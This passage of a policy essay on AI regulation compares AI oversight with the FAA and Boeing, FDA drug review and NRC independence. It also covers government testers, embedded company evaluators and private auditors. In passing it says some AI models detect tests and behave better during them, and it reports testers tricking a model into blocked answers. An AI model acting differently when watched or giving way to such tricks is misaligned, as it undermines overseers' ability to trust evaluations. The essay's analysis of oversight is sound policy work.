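### Aviation: the manufacturer checks itself

For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has authorized some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft meet its standards, because Boeing has more engineers and knows the aircraft better. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of the work itself.

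Boeing installed software on the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and made the software more powerful during development. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. In its 2020 investigation, the House transportation committee described FAA managers who overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the employees who did checks for the FAA reported "undue pressure".

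The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash, in Ethiopia the following March, killed 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. In 2020, Congress tightened the rules under which the FAA delegates safety certification work to manufacturers.

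No passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline between February 2009 and April 2018, although manufacturers did much of the FAA's checking throughout that period. Delegation worked as long as a manufacturer was honest about its designs, but the FAA had little chance of noticing when it wasn't.

### What a legislature can change

Putting the burden of proof on companies looks like the most valuable of these features, because it helps even a regulator that is short of staff and information. Suppose an AI agency can properly examine only 4 of the 10 frontier models that developers finish in a year. Developers will release the other six unexamined if they may release any model unless the agency objects, but those six will have to wait if release requires the agency's approval. Requiring approval makes the public safer, but people lose the benefits of any safe models that are held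 back. Developers would also press for more examiners, because the delays would cost them money.

Proving an AI model safe is harder than proving a drug safe. Merrell could have tested thalidomide on pregnant animals, whereas some AI models can detect a test and may behave better during it. A law could still require developers to show that they ran specified tests and that their safeguards withstood determined attempts to bypass them.

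A single mandate is easy to write into law, though the NRC's early years suggest also hiring some of the staff from elsewhere. Companies pay for most of the NRC's budget and nearly half of the FDA's, which is less dangerous than it sounds if a company owes the fee whatever the agency decides. But companies can get something in return for their fees, as they did when the FDA's fees came with deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn's *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of the data.

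Technical staff cost more in AI than in most fields because developers pay so well. Limits on later jobs would prevent a repeat of the Louisiana inspector's job negotiations, but they also make recruiting harder, so an agency that bars its engineers from joining a developer for two years after they leave may have to pay them more. A narrower rule that takes officials off a company's case as soon as they discuss a job there would cost less.

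### Who can fire the regulator?

The remaining feature is protection from dismissal, which Congress can no longer give the heads of most regulatory commissions. In March 2025, President Trump fired FTC commissioners Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Slaughter sued.

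In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court majority ruled against Slaughter, reasoning that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises it for the president must be removable at will. The Court treated the FTC as exercising executive power when it makes rules, decides cases or sues. An AI regulator that could block a model or fine its developer would almost certainly have at least one of these powers.

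The Court ruled the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, that Federal Reserve governors may keep their protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition to cite.

In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license AI developers. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, argues that the ruling takes such an agency "off the table". Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided* expects a smaller effect, because presidents already influenced independent agencies by choosing their members and leaders. That argument is convincing for an agency's general direction but less so for a particular decision, such as whether to block a model that the president wants released, because before the ruling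 a commissioner could have refused and stayed in office.

The four industry cases give little support to the idea that protecting an agency's leaders from dismissal makes it firm. The NRC's commissioners had the same protection as the FTC's when the reactor at Three Mile Island melted down. Kemeny's commission then recommended replacing them with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. The FDA made the firmest decision of the four, and its head had no such protection. Kelsey was an ordinary medical officer, so protecting technical staff may matter more than protecting commissioners. *Slaughter* did not settle whether technical staff can be protected.

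Congress can still limit a president's control through an agency's procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes for any decision. A president who fired the two members from the other party could not get a decision from the remaining three. But the four-vote rule helps safety only if developers need the commission's approval to release a model. If they may release it unless the commission objects, firing two members would leave the commission unable to block a release.

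Officials whom a president can fire can still be strict. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, which in practice forced it to shut the models off for everyone. Wilf-Townsend objects that the government published no standard and, by Anthropic's account, did not explain the security problem in detail. Outsiders could not tell whether Lutnick was protecting the public or punishing a company that had recently fought the Pentagon in court. Regulators need to be predictable as well as firm, because developers cannot prepare for a test that officials invent after a release.

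### Government testers without the power to insist

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI systems. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, he proposes having experts establish what a model can do and leaving elected officials to decide how much danger to accept. A president could still ignore a bad test result, but would find it harder to hide one that several organizations had confirmed.

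This separation might also get around part of the *Slaughter* ruling. The Court said that not every federal office necessarily exercises executive power, and it did not define the limits. Congress could try to protect the leaders of a body that only tests models and publishes the results from removal. Courts would have to decide whether that is lawful, and the leaders would probably lose that protection if the body could also force a developer to hand over a model.

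The United States already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its leaders answer to the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department's job is to promote American business, so CAISI has a milder form of the AEC's problem.

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published its first evaluation in November 2024. Together with its British counterpart, it tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 36 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Testers could also trick it into giving "answers that should have been prevented". The US institute had access through voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could report this weakness but had no power to delay the model until Anthropic fixed it. Kelsey could delay thalidomide even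 though she knew less about the drug than Merrell did.

Testers who depend on voluntary access can also become more lenient. If an institute publishes an embarrassing result, the developer may give it less time with the next model. A legal right of access, like the one the European Commission now has, would remove that threat.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside organizations have recently started working inside AI developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators would need to watch training, see how a company uses its models internally and check whether its monitoring works.

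Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

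OpenAI followed on November 16 by making agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's three levels of access with Apollo's agreement.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Can they publish without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first level (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | No |
| Anthropic, second level | More information | Yes, though Anthropic can black out some passages |
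| Anthropic, third level (METR) | Nearly what its own risk assessors see | Yes, with similar limits |
| OpenAI (Apollo) | Selected models, training data and records; approved employees | Yes, but OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |

METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Apollo can explain how missing evidence affects its conclusions. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

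Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance.

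That restriction can keep a lot from evaluators. Suppose 5 of a developer's 1,000 employees know about a serious safety failure, and the company has approved 50 employees for interviews. If it chose the 50 at random, the chance of including at least one of the five would be only about 23 percent. A company that wanted to hide the failure could leave out all five. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to give them more access over time.

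In September, Apollo argued for access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted less. It may reasonably have judged that four months of limited access was better than nothing, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission has little power to insist on better terms. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom governments place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and the bank cannot choose them or send them away.

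Money can weaken evaluators' independence too. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a developer should do this work. Goodfire, by contrast, reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than outside oversight.

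Audits required by law, as in Illinois, do not need the developer's permission, and liability can give the developer more reason to act on the findings. If an auditor warns in writing that a test environment is insecure and the developer ignores the warning, victims of a later attack can use the warning as evidence in court. Where evaluation is voluntary, that legal risk gives a developer a reason to keep evaluators from finding problems.

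### The case for private regulators

Some scholars would give private organizations much more of the regulator's job. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes two problems with the usual approaches. Governments lack the technical skill to turn laws into workable requirements for AI, and industry bodies have that skill but weren't elected to decide how much risk the public should accept.

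In their system, a government would set the results it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that showed they could achieve those results, and require every company to buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, such as software that continuously checks samples of a bank's automated decisions. They could also work in many countries under separate licenses. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate AI, though he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

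*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, but certified developers could not be sued for harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and be a poor choice politically. Competing private bodies could try different methods, so one body's mistake would not affect the whole industry. He would also regulate companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and a threshold based on today's models soon goes out of date.

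Ball's incentive, protection from lawsuits, is weakest for catastrophes, because a developer that could never pay for the damage already escapes most of the cost. The protection is worth more for smaller harms, such as fraud, where the threat of a lawsuit may already be making companies careful. The most reckless developer could also decline to take part.

Hadfield and Clark's system is compulsory, so it would reach that developer, but it depends on results that a government can measure. Car accidents happen often enough to compare one private regulator with another, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a strict private regulator holds the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 0.1 percent and a lax one allows 1 percent. There is a 95 percent chance that the lax one will have no catastrophe in five years. Its record would then look as good as the strict one's and its service would probably be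 cheaper, so developers would choose it. The government would have to judge private regulators by their methods, which takes the technical skill that Hadfield and Clark say it lacks. They acknowledge that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance.

Companies can also capture private regulators that depend on them for income. Wilf-Townsend supports private oversight but gives two cautionary examples. Private credit rating agencies, which the US financial system relied on, contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied auditors whom factories chose and paid to measure their pollution. The auditors systematically underreported it. The researchers then gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a common fund and faced better monitoring. Those auditors reported more accurately,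 and pollution fell. These changes were made together, so the result does not show which mattered most.

An AI law could copy this arrangement. Suppose an auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer and thinks that a harsh report would cut its chance of keeping the contract from 90 percent to 40 percent. An honest but harsh report would then cost it $5 million on average. If all developers paid into a common fund and a public office assigned auditors at random, a harsh report would cost the auditor nothing. Random assignment would be hard at first because few organizations can audit a frontier developer, but a guaranteed income might attract more.

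Government officials would still have to license the auditors, run the fund and act on the auditors' findings. Wilf-Townsend expects private auditors to be harder for a president to control than agency staff, because a license can last for years and the law can require a formal process to revoke it. Freedman would withdraw accreditation from any auditor that lost its independence. But after *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss whoever decides to withdraw it, so Congress would do better to write the grounds for revoking a license into the law and let auditors challenge a revocation in court.
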